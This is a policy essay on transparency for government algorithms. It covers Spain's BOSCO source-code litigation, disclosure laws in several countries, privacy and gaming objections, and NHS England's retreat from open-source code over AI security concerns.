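|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Energy ministry | No answer | None given |
| February 2019 | Transparency Council | Refusal | Intellectual property |
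| December 2021 | Central Administrative Court No. 8 | Refusal; Civio to pay €2,000 in costs | Intellectual property and security |
| April 2024 | National High Court | Refusal; Civio to pay €1,500 in costs | Intellectual property and security |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Order to give Civio access | Public interest outweighed both |

The Transparency Council rejected the ministry's security arguments in 2019, but the courts accepted them. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, the 2024 judgment relied on a report by a government IT official, who argued that someone with the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or get into the tax agency's databases. Civio answered that the code should not contain the passwords for those databases. While the government was defending BOSCO's secrecy, it published the code of Radar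 Covid, its contact-tracing app, and called this an exercise in transparency.

The intellectual property claim was also odd, since the ministry had written the program itself and was not selling it. AlgorithmWatch repeatedly asked the ministry whose copyright it was protecting and got no concrete answer.

The lower courts made a better argument, that BOSCO is only a tool within a legal procedure. The decree determines who is entitled to the discount, so a court can check any refusal against it without seeing how the program reached its result. This works for an applicant who suspects a mistake and can afford to challenge it. But as Wisner Glusko points out, the people BOSCO rejected had no way of knowing that the error was the program's and not their own. Individual appeals would also correct only one refusal at a time and leave the fault in the program.

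Other authorities changed their positions during the case. From 2021 the Transparency Council treated algorithms as public information in several decisions, including two about pension calculations, and it stopped opposing Civio's request. In November 2023 the data protection authority found that the ministry had broken EU data protection law because it had not told applicants that the decision was automated or explained the logic, had not arranged for them to get a human review, and had not assessed the risks beforehand. The authority ordered the ministry to correct these failings, which helps individual applicants but doesn't give outsiders anything to test.

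### The Supreme Court's reasoning

*Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (Civio, 2025) summarises Civio's appeal, which argued that even judges could not verify whether BOSCO followed the law without seeing the code. The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September 2025. It held that access to public information is a constitutional right, so an agency cannot refuse a request just by naming an exception in the transparency law. The agency has to show what harm disclosure would do in that case, and the courts have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in the information.

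The judges gave the public interest a lot of weight. BOSCO makes the decision instead of advising an official, and it gives no reasons. A mistake in the program can deny the discount to thousands of people, which the court called a "multiplier effect". The people affected are often poor, and no independent authority checks that such programs work properly. The court also counted Civio's role as a watchdog in its favour.

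The court then addressed the lower courts' view that BOSCO was a mere tool. Spanish law requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. The court reasoned that when a program produces a decision, the reasons are in the parameters that determine the code. Anyone who wants to know whether a refusal had a lawful basis may therefore have to read the code.

The court accepted that copyright covers BOSCO but found little for it to protect. Copyright lets creators recover their costs by controlling how others use their work. The ministry has no competitors and wrote BOSCO because electricity law required it to. The ministry had also never explained how disclosure would harm it.

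The court acknowledged that releasing code can carry security risks. But the argument that disclosure makes any program's weaknesses more serious would justify refusing every request for code. The judges thought outside scrutiny might equally help the government find and fix weaknesses, and cited Radar Covid. They also noted that BOSCO's code contains no personal data about applicants.

### The limits of the ruling

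Civio overstated the judgment's reach when it wrote afterward that the ruling now applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. Wisner Glusko reads the judgment as requiring a fresh weighing in each case, and several of the facts that decided this one will often be absent from others. For example, a risk score that staff can ignore, like Chicago's, does not make the decision by itself. A private individual who asks for code might also have a weaker claim than an established watchdog.

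The order is also narrower than an open-source release. Wisner Glusko reports that Civio may not distribute the code or use it for other purposes without the government's permission. Civio can look for errors and presumably report them, but other programmers can't repeat its work on the same files. This is a serious restriction for a program that affects millions of households, because readers would have to trust Civio's account much as they had to trust the ministry's.

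The court did not settle whether a program must be disclosed when a company owns it. Its reasoning on copyright depended largely on public ownership, so a vendor would have a stronger case than the ministry did. Wisner Glusko cites other legal scholars who argue that private development should not by itself prevent access.

Spanish lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changes. Juli Ponce Solé called it a landmark, while Alejandro Huergo Lora, who had defended the earlier refusals, thought it had received more attention than its substance justified. FSFE welcomed the ruling but stressed that it sets a precedent only in Spain. In the Netherlands, a court upheld a refusal to release the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

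### Whether anyone has examined the code

After winning the case, Civio wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it was still waiting for the code at the end of the year, and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio had not announced receiving the code on its English news page by 30 August 2026, though that page has few entries. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), a grant announcement from the Digital Freedom Fund, does not mention a delivery either. It is therefore unclear whether the ministry has complied, and Civio does not appear to have published any findings from the code.

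The only known errors in BOSCO are still those Civio found in the design documents in 2019. They show that a good specification can be very useful for finding errors, at least when the program applies fixed legal rules and anyone can compare the specification with the decree.

The delay fits a wider pattern in Spain, where Civio counted more than 1,200 transparency rulings that public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government. Civio is now preparing new requests based on the BOSCO judgment, including some about algorithms in social security and public employment services. The Digital Freedom Fund has given it €25,000 to document how agencies resist disclosure and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

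### Disclosure rules elsewhere

The table compares Spain's position with the main rules elsewhere.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it makes public | Whether the public can get code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's transparency law, after the BOSCO judgment | Public administrations | Information that someone requests | Case by case, possibly with limits on sharing |
| France's Digital Republic Law (2016) | Public administrations | Administrative documents, including source code | Yes, on request, with exceptions |
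| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Federal departments | Impact assessments | Yes, if the government owns it, with exceptions |
| Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools (2019) | Builders and users of the tools | Records and data used to build and validate a tool | Probably, as part of those records |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Register entries | No |
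| US federal AI inventories | Federal agencies | Lists of AI uses | No |
| US SHARE IT Act (2024) | Federal agencies | Basic details of custom-built code | No, only other agencies |
| EU AI Act database | Providers of high-risk AI, and public bodies that use it | Registration entries | No |

France has the most direct general rule. Its law names source code as a type of administrative document, so a requester does not have to persuade a court that code counts as information. But the law has exceptions for the security of information systems and the detection of offences, and CNAF cited the risk of fraud when it withheld its benefit model. Other laws can override the general right. In 2019 the Conseil d'État ruled that a university did not have to give a students' union the algorithm it used to sort applicants, because a separate law on admissions gave access only to the applicants.

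Idaho's law is much narrower but requires more disclosure for the tools it covers. It applies to scores that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, not to tools used for benefits, policing or inspections. The records and data used to build and validate a tool must be open to "public inspection, auditing, and testing", and defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores. If other states had the same law, ProPublica's critics would not have had to reconstruct part of COMPAS from a scatter plot.

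Canada's directive is an internal government policy that requires departments to complete a questionnaire about an automated system's risks and publish the result before using the system. As first issued, it also required them to release custom code that the government owns, unless the code handles highly classified data or an exemption applies. The directive's definition of an automated system includes programs that follow fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian equivalent of BOSCO.

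A system like BOSCO would probably not have to be registered in the EU's database, because the AI Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, however many people it affects. CNAF's model could also be exempt, because the European Commission's guidelines do not count logistic regression as AI. The entry for a system that does count must briefly describe its purpose, inputs and operating logic. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

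The Act's duties on high-risk systems, including registration, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as benefits and policing.

The British standard is based on government policy, which has required entries from central departments since 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people.

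The United States has separate rules for code, which mainly serve the government itself. The SHARE IT Act, signed in December 2024, requires agencies to share custom-built code with one another so that they don't pay twice for the same software. They must publish a listing of the code but need not publish the code itself. White House guidance from March 2024 had gone further for AI, directing agencies to publish the custom code and models they were using unless an exception applied. An April 2025 memo replaced that guidance and put more emphasis on sharing within government. An outside researcher may therefore learn that an agency has a program but be unable to read its code.

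A right to source code may not be enough to examine a predictive model. BOSCO's code contains its rules, so anyone with the code can invent applicants and see which flag each one gets. But an agency using a logistic regression could release the fitting code and withhold the weights. Idaho's wording avoids this problem by also covering the data. Under laws that mention only code, an agency could dispute whether it must release the weights.

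### What a register entry lets a reader test

Catalonia publishes an entry for a system quite similar to BOSCO. Energy companies there must find out whether a household is at risk before cutting off its supply, and the system automates the report that gives them this information. Open Administration of Catalonia's *Automation of the energy poverty report (or IRER)* names the public body responsible, a contact address and the outside supplier, BPM Consultants. It also lists the system's inputs. The companies send an identification number, a municipality code and the account holder's postal address, and a government data-sharing service supplies the data used to calculate a coefficient.

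This is a fairly good description. A resident can tell whom to contact, and a lawyer can check whether the system uses a type of data that it shouldn't. An expert might notice that a relevant input, such as household size, is missing. But a list of inputs can't show whether the program handles them correctly.

Suppose the rules add up the incomes of everyone at an address, and a programmer accidentally counts one pension twice. The list of inputs would be the same with or without the error. The following table shows what a reader would need in order to find this and similar errors.

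| Question | What a description like the Catalan one offers | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system use suitable data? | A list of inputs and where they come from | Exact definitions of each input |
| Do its rules match the law? | A general account of how it works | Full formula and thresholds |
| Does the program follow its rules? | Nothing to run | Code or a working copy, with invented households |
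| How often is it wrong? | No way to count errors | Past results compared with checks by hand |
| Did a given version decide a given case? | A contact to ask | Dated versions and a record of the case |

The material for the first three tests doesn't need to include personal data, so an agency could attach a specification, the code and a few dozen invented households with their correct results to an entry like this one. A reader could run the program on those households, then change one fact at a time. For BOSCO, for example, the reader could test a large family just above and just below the income limit, or a widow with and without a retirement pension. Preparing these files would take more work than writing a register entry, but the ministry already had BOSCO's specification and test results when Civio asked for them.

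### Vendors, trade secrets and contracts

Many agencies cannot publish a system like this because they bought it from a company. The company may claim copyright, which restricts copying, or trade secrecy, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Trade secrecy is the bigger obstacle to scrutiny, because letting the public read the code would end the secret. A freedom-of-information request may not produce the code either, since these laws generally apply to records an agency holds. If the program runs on the vendor's computers, the agency might have only the scores.

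US federal law makes it fairly easy for companies to keep such records private. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information can be exempt from disclosure if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Spain's Supreme Court, by contrast, expected the ministry to explain what harm disclosure would cause it.

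Some courts have dealt with secrecy without making the code public. In February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of automated decisions about them. If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling helps people who receive these decisions, but it doesn't help researchers who want to test the whole system.

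Houston's school district used secret software from the company SAS to score teachers, who could lose their jobs over low scores and had no way to check them. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The judge reasoned that if secret scores make a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to stop the agency from relying on them while letting the company keep its secrets. This puts the burden of secrecy on the agency that chose the product, which has more power over the vendor than a teacher or benefit claimant does.

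An agency has most of its power to require disclosure before it signs the contract. It can require the vendor to deliver the code, weights, documentation and test results for every version, and can buy the right to publish them. If the vendor won't agree to publication, the agency can at least insist that it let outside experts test the system. The agency can also make bidders list the specific parts they consider secret, so that they can't later claim secrecy for everything from the formula to the user manual.

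Under Canada's 2019 directive, a department that licenses proprietary software for automated decisions must obtain every released version and keep the right to examine and test it for audits, investigations and court cases. The department must also be able to authorise outsiders to examine and test the software. Idaho took a more direct approach by barring anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk tool from citing trade secrecy to keep records covered by its law out of a court case.

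Some vendors will charge more or decline to bid if a contract includes such terms, and a small town has less influence over them than a national government. A company that licenses a general-purpose language model to thousands of customers is unlikely to give one of them the weights. The agency could still demand its own prompts, settings and logs, along with permission for outsiders to run test cases. But an agency has little reason to accept secrecy for a formula with 16 inputs, since it could hire someone to fit a similar model to its own records and own the result.

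## Reasons to withhold: privacy, gaming and security

An agency that owns its model outright may still have good reasons to withhold parts of it. The case records contain private information about people. Claimants who know the model's weights may change their behavior to get a better score, and the code may help someone break into the agency's computers. These concerns apply to different parts of a release, so an agency that has to withhold its records can often still publish its formula.

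### Finding a person in records without names

Benefit, health and court records contain facts that people would not want their neighbours or employers to read. Even after the names are deleted, anyone who already knows a few facts about a person can use them to find that person's record. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States.

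Suppose a city publishes the records of 30,000 benefit recipients, with birth dates spread over 60 years, two sexes and 25 postcodes. That makes about 1.1 million possible combinations. If people were spread evenly across them, about 97% would have a combination that nobody else shared. Replacing the birth date with a ten-year age band leaves 300 combinations, with about 100 people in each. But adding ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person owns a car, would make about 90% of people unique again.

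Rotterdam accidentally released its welfare-fraud records to reporters. Removing the names had done little to protect the people in them, because the records held hundreds of facts about each person. The city could only ask the reporters to delete the records. If a city accidentally posts such records on a public website, it cannot ask everyone who has a copy to delete it, because it cannot find out who they are.

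The objection is much weaker for Chicago's restaurants. They are businesses, and the city was already publishing their inspection results.

### What the weights reveal about the people behind them

A trained model can leak facts about its training data even if the agency never releases the data. In a logistic regression fitted without a penalty on large weights, the predictions for the training cases in any category used as an input add up to the number of those cases that had the outcome:

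Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. In the sample for the French family-benefits model, a legal guardian manages about 360 of the 12,000 files (3%), and about 22 of those contained a large overpayment. The predictions for the 360 households therefore add up to about 22, but that total doesn't show which households had a large overpayment.

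If a category contains only one person, the fitting procedure tries to match that person's outcome exactly, which pushes the category's weight towards plus or minus infinity. A reader who sees an enormous positive weight and knows who the person is can tell what happened to them. A penalty like the one in Chicago's model keeps the weight finite, but the weight's sign may still reveal the outcome.

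An agency can prevent this by merging rare categories before it fits the model. CNAF's model used 12,000 files and at most 17 inputs in either sub-model, so its weights reveal practically nothing about any one household. Privacy is therefore a good reason for CNAF to withhold its case records but a poor one to withhold the weights.

Models made of many decision trees can leak more about the people in their training data. A branch may end in a group of only a few people, and the number stored there depends on what happened to them. These models also tend to make more confident predictions for the cases they were fitted to, so someone who can run the model may be able to guess whether a particular person was in the data. If an agency fitted a fraud model to past investigations, a correct guess would reveal that it had investigated the person.

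### Chicago's clusters

Chicago's internal model is unusual because its weights are themselves sensitive. The weight assigned to each inspector in effect measures how often that employee cites restaurants compared with colleagues. Publishing it could expose a strict inspector to pressure from owners, or a lenient one to accusations of not doing the job.

Replacing the names with random codes would not have solved this. A restaurant owner who remembered which inspector came on a certain date could look up that inspection, find the inspector's code, and use it to find all the inspector's other visits. With six clusters of roughly five inspectors each, the owner can learn only which cluster the inspector belongs to.

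Grouping inspectors into clusters prevents a detailed comparison between them. But the clusters' hit rates differ so much that inspectors can still get a reputation for being strict or lenient.

The grouping also prevented outsiders from analyzing individual inspectors, so they cannot tell whether everyone in the purple cluster cites violations unusually often or only one or two people do. This matters because the department might rewrite its guidance for everybody in the first case but retrain only those people in the second. The city could have helped by publishing the lowest and highest individual hit rates in each cluster, without linking them to particular inspections.

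### Synthetic data, noise and supervised access

Agencies with more sensitive records can publish synthetic data, meaning invented records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Staff fit a statistical model to the real records and draw new ones from it. Outsiders can use the invented records to check that a program runs, or to see how its scores respond to different inputs. They cannot use them to measure the program's real error rates, because the synthetic outcomes come from the staff's statistical model. If that model left out a link between, say, language skills and wrongful accusations, the invented records won't contain it either.

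Another option is to publish real statistics with random noise added. Differential privacy, a widely used standard for this, limits how much any one person's record can change the chance of a given result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, including a person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a simple count at that setting, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

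Rotterdam could have used differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, to release the number of people under 27 in its training data. The true number was 52, and a published figure of 40 or 65 would still have been far below the 880 expected in a representative sample. But noise of that size would have made it impossible to tell how many of the 52 had broken the rules. Differential privacy therefore works well for large groups and large faults, but poorly for comparing error rates in small groups.

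Under supervised access, researchers work with the real records in a secure setting. Staff usually check every table before releasing it and may withhold any that describes only a few people. A researcher may therefore find a problem affecting a small group but be unable to publish the evidence.

Outsiders don't need to see any records if they write the code and officials run it, as Kannan and colleagues proposed for Chicago. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records, works in roughly this way. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the platform runs them on the real records, and the code becomes public. Other people can then read exactly what analysis the researchers ran, which a private audit doesn't allow.

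This arrangement suits questions someone has already thought of. Staff could easily have run a program that counted Rotterdam's training cases by age. The mistake Barenstein found in ProPublica's COMPAS data would have been harder to catch, because a researcher had to notice something odd about the dates before knowing what to test. The agency can also refuse to run a program or take months to run it, so the arrangement needs a deadline and a public list of requests.

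### How people could game a score

A score is useful only while its inputs correlate with the outcome it predicts. Someone who knows the weights may be able to change an input without changing the outcome. The agency then checks the wrong people and misses the cheats who studied the formula.

Someone could plausibly game CNAF's published model. It applies an odds ratio of 2.9 to households that repeatedly lower their pre-filled income, but only if the corrections average more than 150 euros a month. Someone who wanted to hide income could keep the corrections to 140 euros a month, or 1,680 euros a year. For a household that the model would otherwise put at 40% risk, staying below the limit lowers the risk to about 19%. If CNAF had not published the limit, a person trying to cheat would have to guess it.

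Whether this is worth doing depends on what the person gains. Let q₁ be the chance of a check before the change, q₂ the chance after it, L the cost of a check to the person and c the cost of making the change. Gaming pays if:

(q₁ − q₂) × L > c

In Chicago, there is little to gain from gaming the model, because a lower score usually only delays an inspection. Someone committing benefit fraud can gain a lot, since avoiding a check may mean keeping the money. The effort needed to game a model depends on which input has to be changed.

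| Kind of input | Examples | What a person could do with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the person's control | Weather and inspector group in Chicago; a defendant's age in COMPAS | Nothing |
| Expensive to change | Alcohol licence in Chicago; large benefit payments in France | Lower the score by giving up income |
| Worth improving | Critical violation at a restaurant's last inspection | Lower the score by keeping a cleaner kitchen |
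| Easy to fake | Answers about drug use in COMPAS; income corrections just below CNAF's limit | Lower the score without changing anything that matters |

Publishing a weight for a past violation may help, because it gives owners another reason to keep their kitchens clean. Chicago's model also has an input that owners could easily manipulate. Requests to replace garbage carts nearby slightly lower a restaurant's score, so an owner could file many of them. But the owner would gain little, because ten extra units on that input would reduce a 14% risk only to about 13.5%.

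The weights worth keeping secret are those for inputs that are easy to fake. An agency could withhold these and publish the rest, or replace the inputs with facts it can check against other records. It could also keep secret the current score that triggers a check, so that cheats don't know how far they need to lower theirs. CNAF's local offices already create some of this uncertainty because they stop at different points on their lists.

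Random checks also help, because people can't lower their chance of being checked by changing their inputs. But CNAF's annual survey covers only 6,000 of 13.8 million households, or about one in 2,300, which is too few to deter anyone.

Besides affecting fraud, publication might discourage people from correcting errors. Someone whose employer reported the wrong income may learn that corrections raise the score and leave the mistake alone. That person avoids suspicion but may lose benefits. Secrecy would prevent this, but CNAF could also prevent it by removing the input or verifying corrections quickly.

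### Whether publication has led to evasion

The best evidence that disclosure can lead to gaming comes from Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that an unusual number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off around the time local officials received the formula. The effect was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

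This shows that manipulation is a real danger when a score has a known cut-off and depends on answers that someone can alter. But officials had the formula, not the general public, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the manipulation. The people who enter the data often learn how a score works whether or not an agency publishes the formula, and some have their own reasons to change the result.

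Neither Kannan and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues reported Chicago restaurants adapting to the weights, but this is weak evidence because neither team set out to test for it. Owners had little to gain from adapting, so it would be surprising if many had tried.

The French model has been public for less than a year, which is too short to conclude much. CNAF could look for evasion with the method used in Colombia. Suppose that, before publication, about 500 people a quarter lowered their income by 140 to 150 euros a month and another 500 by 150 to 160. If the numbers became 700 and 300 afterwards, people would probably be staying below the 150-euro limit on purpose. CNAF's random surveys could also show whether the published inputs still correlate with overpayments as strongly as before. Outsiders cannot run either test without the records.

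CNAF's conduct makes the gaming argument less convincing. After publishing the current weights, it kept defending the secrecy of the previous version in court. Someone planning fraud now would want the current formula, which is already public. The old one could at most help people who want to know why CNAF checked them in the past. The argument was stronger in 2022, when CNAF was still using the version it wanted to protect.

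### NHS England's order to close its code

In spring 2026 a different objection led NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, to withdraw code it had already published. It told staff to make all their code repositories (the folders that hold a program's files and their history) private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, which an internal engineering board would approve only for an "explicit and exceptional need".

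Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes NHS England's internal guidance on restricting open-source publication, SDLC-8. The guidance cites the ability of AI models to take in large amounts of code and reason about it, and names Anthropic's Mythos. It says public repositories can disclose design decisions and configuration details as well as the code itself. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary and said NHS England would still publish code where there was "a clear need".

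According to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), an analysis by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, NHS England's closures followed reports of actual vulnerabilities in its systems. The reports came through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that this model could discover and exploit weaknesses by itself in controlled conditions.

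The best argument for closing the code is that it gives staff time to repair flaws. A hospital system may be hard to update quickly, and an attack on it can endanger patients. If a model can find a flaw in hours and staff need weeks to repair it, withholding the source code could prevent some attacks in the meantime. Saif Abed, who runs a cyber security advisory firm, called closing the code a sensible temporary step, but also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan for dealing with it.

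Some of the retreat began before Mythos. NHS England removed its open source policy pages in December 2025 and described this as routine tidying. But a source working with the organisation cited security concerns and doubts about its capacity to maintain open-source software, according to *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* in Digital Health News. If the source is right, AI may have strengthened an existing reluctance.

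### The Government Digital Service's advice

On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets technical standards for British departments, published guidance that advises the opposite. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* accepts that source code can help attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage. But it says this advantage is usually small compared with the danger of having a weakness and being slow to fix it. Attackers can also probe a running service without reading its code.

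To see when hiding the code makes a difference, suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find and use a flaw if they have the source code and 30 days if they don't.

| Time the team needs to find and fix the flaw | Days exposed if the code is public | Days exposed if the code is private |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0 |
| 20 days | 10 | 0 |
| 60 days | 50 | 30 |

Closing the code helps the team that needs 20 days, makes no difference to the fast team, and leaves the slow team exposed for a month. AI could reduce both of the attacker's times, perhaps to 1 day and 3 days, and closing the code would then shorten the exposure by at most two days. On these assumptions, faster repairs protect a service much better than secrecy does. NHS England's argument is more persuasive if AI speeds up reading code far more than it speeds up attacks on running systems. Neither side has published measurements that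 would settle this.

The guidance therefore keeps openness as the default and allows narrow exceptions. A team that wants to close its code has to explain in a short threat model who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions should expire unless someone renews them. NHS England's order instead required teams to justify keeping their code public.

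The guidance also sets a minimum standard for public code and the service that runs on it. Each repository needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, automatic scanning and agreed deadlines for repairs. No repository, public or private, may contain passwords or access keys. Teams should also leave out internal server addresses, administrators' login points and security thresholds if publishing them would make an attack much easier. A team that can't meet the standard should get more staff or retire the service. Making the code private does not count as a remedy.

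### The critics' replies

Critics of NHS England made similar points more bluntly. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argues that taking a repository offline stops independent experts from finding and reporting flaws, but doesn't remove existing copies or stop anyone from analysing a live system. OpenSSF objects that NHS England published no threat model and consulted nobody outside the organisation. In a petition to Parliament, *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*, Beedell asks for a return to the earlier rule that publicly funded code should be open unless there is a good reason to close it.

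Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, called the government's guidance "brutal" in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026). He had already helped to back up every NHS repository. The guidance doesn't mention NHS England, but it appeared three days after the order took effect and responds to the same argument.

The point about copies is correct but limited. A copy made in May 2026 contains that month's code, including any flaws still unfixed, but not later code. As NHS England's programs change, old copies become less useful to attackers and to anyone checking what the programs do now. FSFE also goes too far in saying that making repositories private does not protect NHS systems, since the government's guidance concedes that it can slow an attacker down.

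Many of the closed repositories probably posed little risk. List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)*, looked through an archive of code that British public bodies had withdrawn. It was mostly website code, data analysis for government reports and miscellaneous items, along with climate code from the Met Office. List saw little to worry about in what had been withdrawn so far, but was more concerned about how easily officials could delete other things without notice.

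### The position in November and December 2026

NHS England has not reversed its policy. According to OpenSSF, estimates in mid-May of how many repositories it had closed ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. On 23 November, Näder (2026) reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 more had disappeared from their public locations since the beginning of September. About a third of the repositories belonging to four NHS-related organisations had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and the analytical code behind some health statistics.

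The government has not changed its advice, but it has little power to enforce it. OpenSSF says that NHS England has considerable independence from central government's digital rules and that enforcement is inconsistent. Other departments have continued to publish code. In September, the housing ministry released the code of its system for managing data on Ukrainian refugees' hosts and housing. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, says the ministry expects its code to be open, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

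Evidence from the autumn supports parts of both arguments. The security company ControlPlane used Anthropic's commercial models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft login credential in its public code for 18 months. The credential gave access to all the document sites in the organisation's SharePoint system.

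This is the strongest evidence in NHS England's favour, because an attacker could have run the same scan with the same models. It also counts against the idea that public code quickly attracts helpful reviewers, since the credential stayed in the public code for a year and a half. But the Planning Inspectorate had broken the rule against putting credentials in any repository. Making the code private would not have disabled the credential or removed it from existing copies, so the Inspectorate would still have had to cancel it. ControlPlane could find and report the mistake only because the code was public.

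Departments have also used AI to find their own security flaws. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported in June that they had found and patched hundreds. A larger programme, Project Dromos, then examined 548 repositories and found 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. The government confirmed the results on 1 December and has put another £24 million into the work. It says staff have fixed all the critical weaknesses and there is no evidence that anyone exploited them.

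These results support the view that departments should find and repair flaws quickly, whether or not their code is public. They don't show whether public code is more dangerous, because the total number of flaws does not separate public code from private code. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, notes that the government has not broken the total down by severity or department either. In late November, an attack that may have involved AI tools led the Department for Work and Pensions to take systems offline. The prime minister has ordered a review of the government's cyber defences, which could revive the argument for closing code.

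### A scoring formula is not a live service

Most of this dispute concerns live services, which accept requests from the internet and hold data worth stealing. In October the UK government took dozens of official websites offline because of a software flaw, and a minister told the House of Lords that it had done so to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). A scoring formula doesn't carry this risk, because anyone can multiply Chicago's 16 inputs by their weights on a laptop without connecting to the health department's computers.

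The security risk comes from the code around the formula. That code fetches records from a database and sends scores to staff, so it may contain server addresses, login details or flaws in how it handles requests. An agency can leave that code out and publish a separate package with the weights, the definitions of the inputs and some invented test cases.

The separate package can't show whether the live program follows the published rule, and some of the worst errors are in that program. Lawyers could not have discovered the hidden function in New York's DNA software from a description of its formula. To find faults like that, outsiders need the code that actually runs or supervised access to a working copy. Agencies will then have to address the security objection properly, as Spain's ministry had to with BOSCO, where the Supreme Court rejected a general claim that disclosure makes software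 less safe.

Old research code is an intermediate case. Chicago's public repository has not changed since 2019, and under the British standard an agency should clearly mark such a repository as unmaintained and archive it. Outdated components could endanger someone who runs the code on their own computer, but they would endanger the health department only if its internal system still used them. The analytical code that NHS organisations have withdrawn is probably also an intermediate case, if it ran on staff computers and not as part of an online service.

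For a fraud model, part of the security objection is the same as the gaming objection. The British guidance lists security thresholds among the details that teams may need to keep out of public code, and an agency could argue that a limit like CNAF's 150 euros is one. It could easily describe the threat, which is that a claimant who hides income would learn the exact limit from the published code and stay just below it. That would justify withholding that one number until the agency next changes it, but not the other weights or the fact that corrections to income raise a household's score.

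## Who examines published models and what changes afterwards

After an agency releases a model, someone still has to examine it, and in Chicago that took years. The city put its restaurant model on GitHub in September 2014 and announced it in 2015, but the first independent analysis, by Kannan and colleagues, came out in October 2019. Singh and colleagues published the first fairness analysis in August 2021.

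The city had already replaced its food code in July 2018, so both teams studied predictions of violations that inspectors no longer recorded in that form. Kannan and colleagues found the change convenient because no new records were being added to the old set, but both teams' advice came late for restaurant owners and diners.

### A meetup and its results

Kannan and colleagues first met the people behind the model at ChiHackNight, a Chicago civic technology meetup that many city employees attend. Volunteers who had worked on the project were also there. These contacts led to meetings with the health department, where the researchers presented their findings.

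Kannan and colleagues learned things from these meetings that they could not have got from the files, such as the officials' explanation for the rise in hit rates after 2015. They concluded that meeting in person was crucial, although everything they had analysed was online.

They recommended that the department investigate why inspectors cite violations at such different rates, stop using the inspector groups as inputs, and find a better measure of success than the hit rate. They also wanted inputs that describe the kitchen itself. Inspectors' written accounts might show which ingredients a restaurant uses, for example, or whether it keeps food on display before serving it.

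There is no public sign that the city acted on this advice. The repository last changed six months before the 2019 analysis appeared. In January 2026, the City of Chicago's project page still featured the seven-day claim and an invitation to improve the model, but it didn't mention either analysis. The department may have changed its internal version, though Kannan and colleagues report no promise to do so.

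The release was more useful to other researchers. Singh and colleagues used the earlier finding about inspectors to work out what it meant for residents. They also asked the model's developers questions. Both research teams worked at universities in Chicago, so a small town that publishes a similar model may struggle to attract any reviewers.

### Counting users and readers

GitHub's counts are a poor guide to how closely people have examined a model. By August 2024, the City of Chicago's repository had 406 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, 42 subscribers to notices of changes, and 130 copies made by other users. A copy could be the start of a serious audit or a student's homework, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

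Reuse by another government would be a better sign of scrutiny, because its staff would have to go through the inputs one by one and replace Chicago's data with their own. But other governments were slow to adopt the model in the first year, as CityLab noted in *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* (2016).

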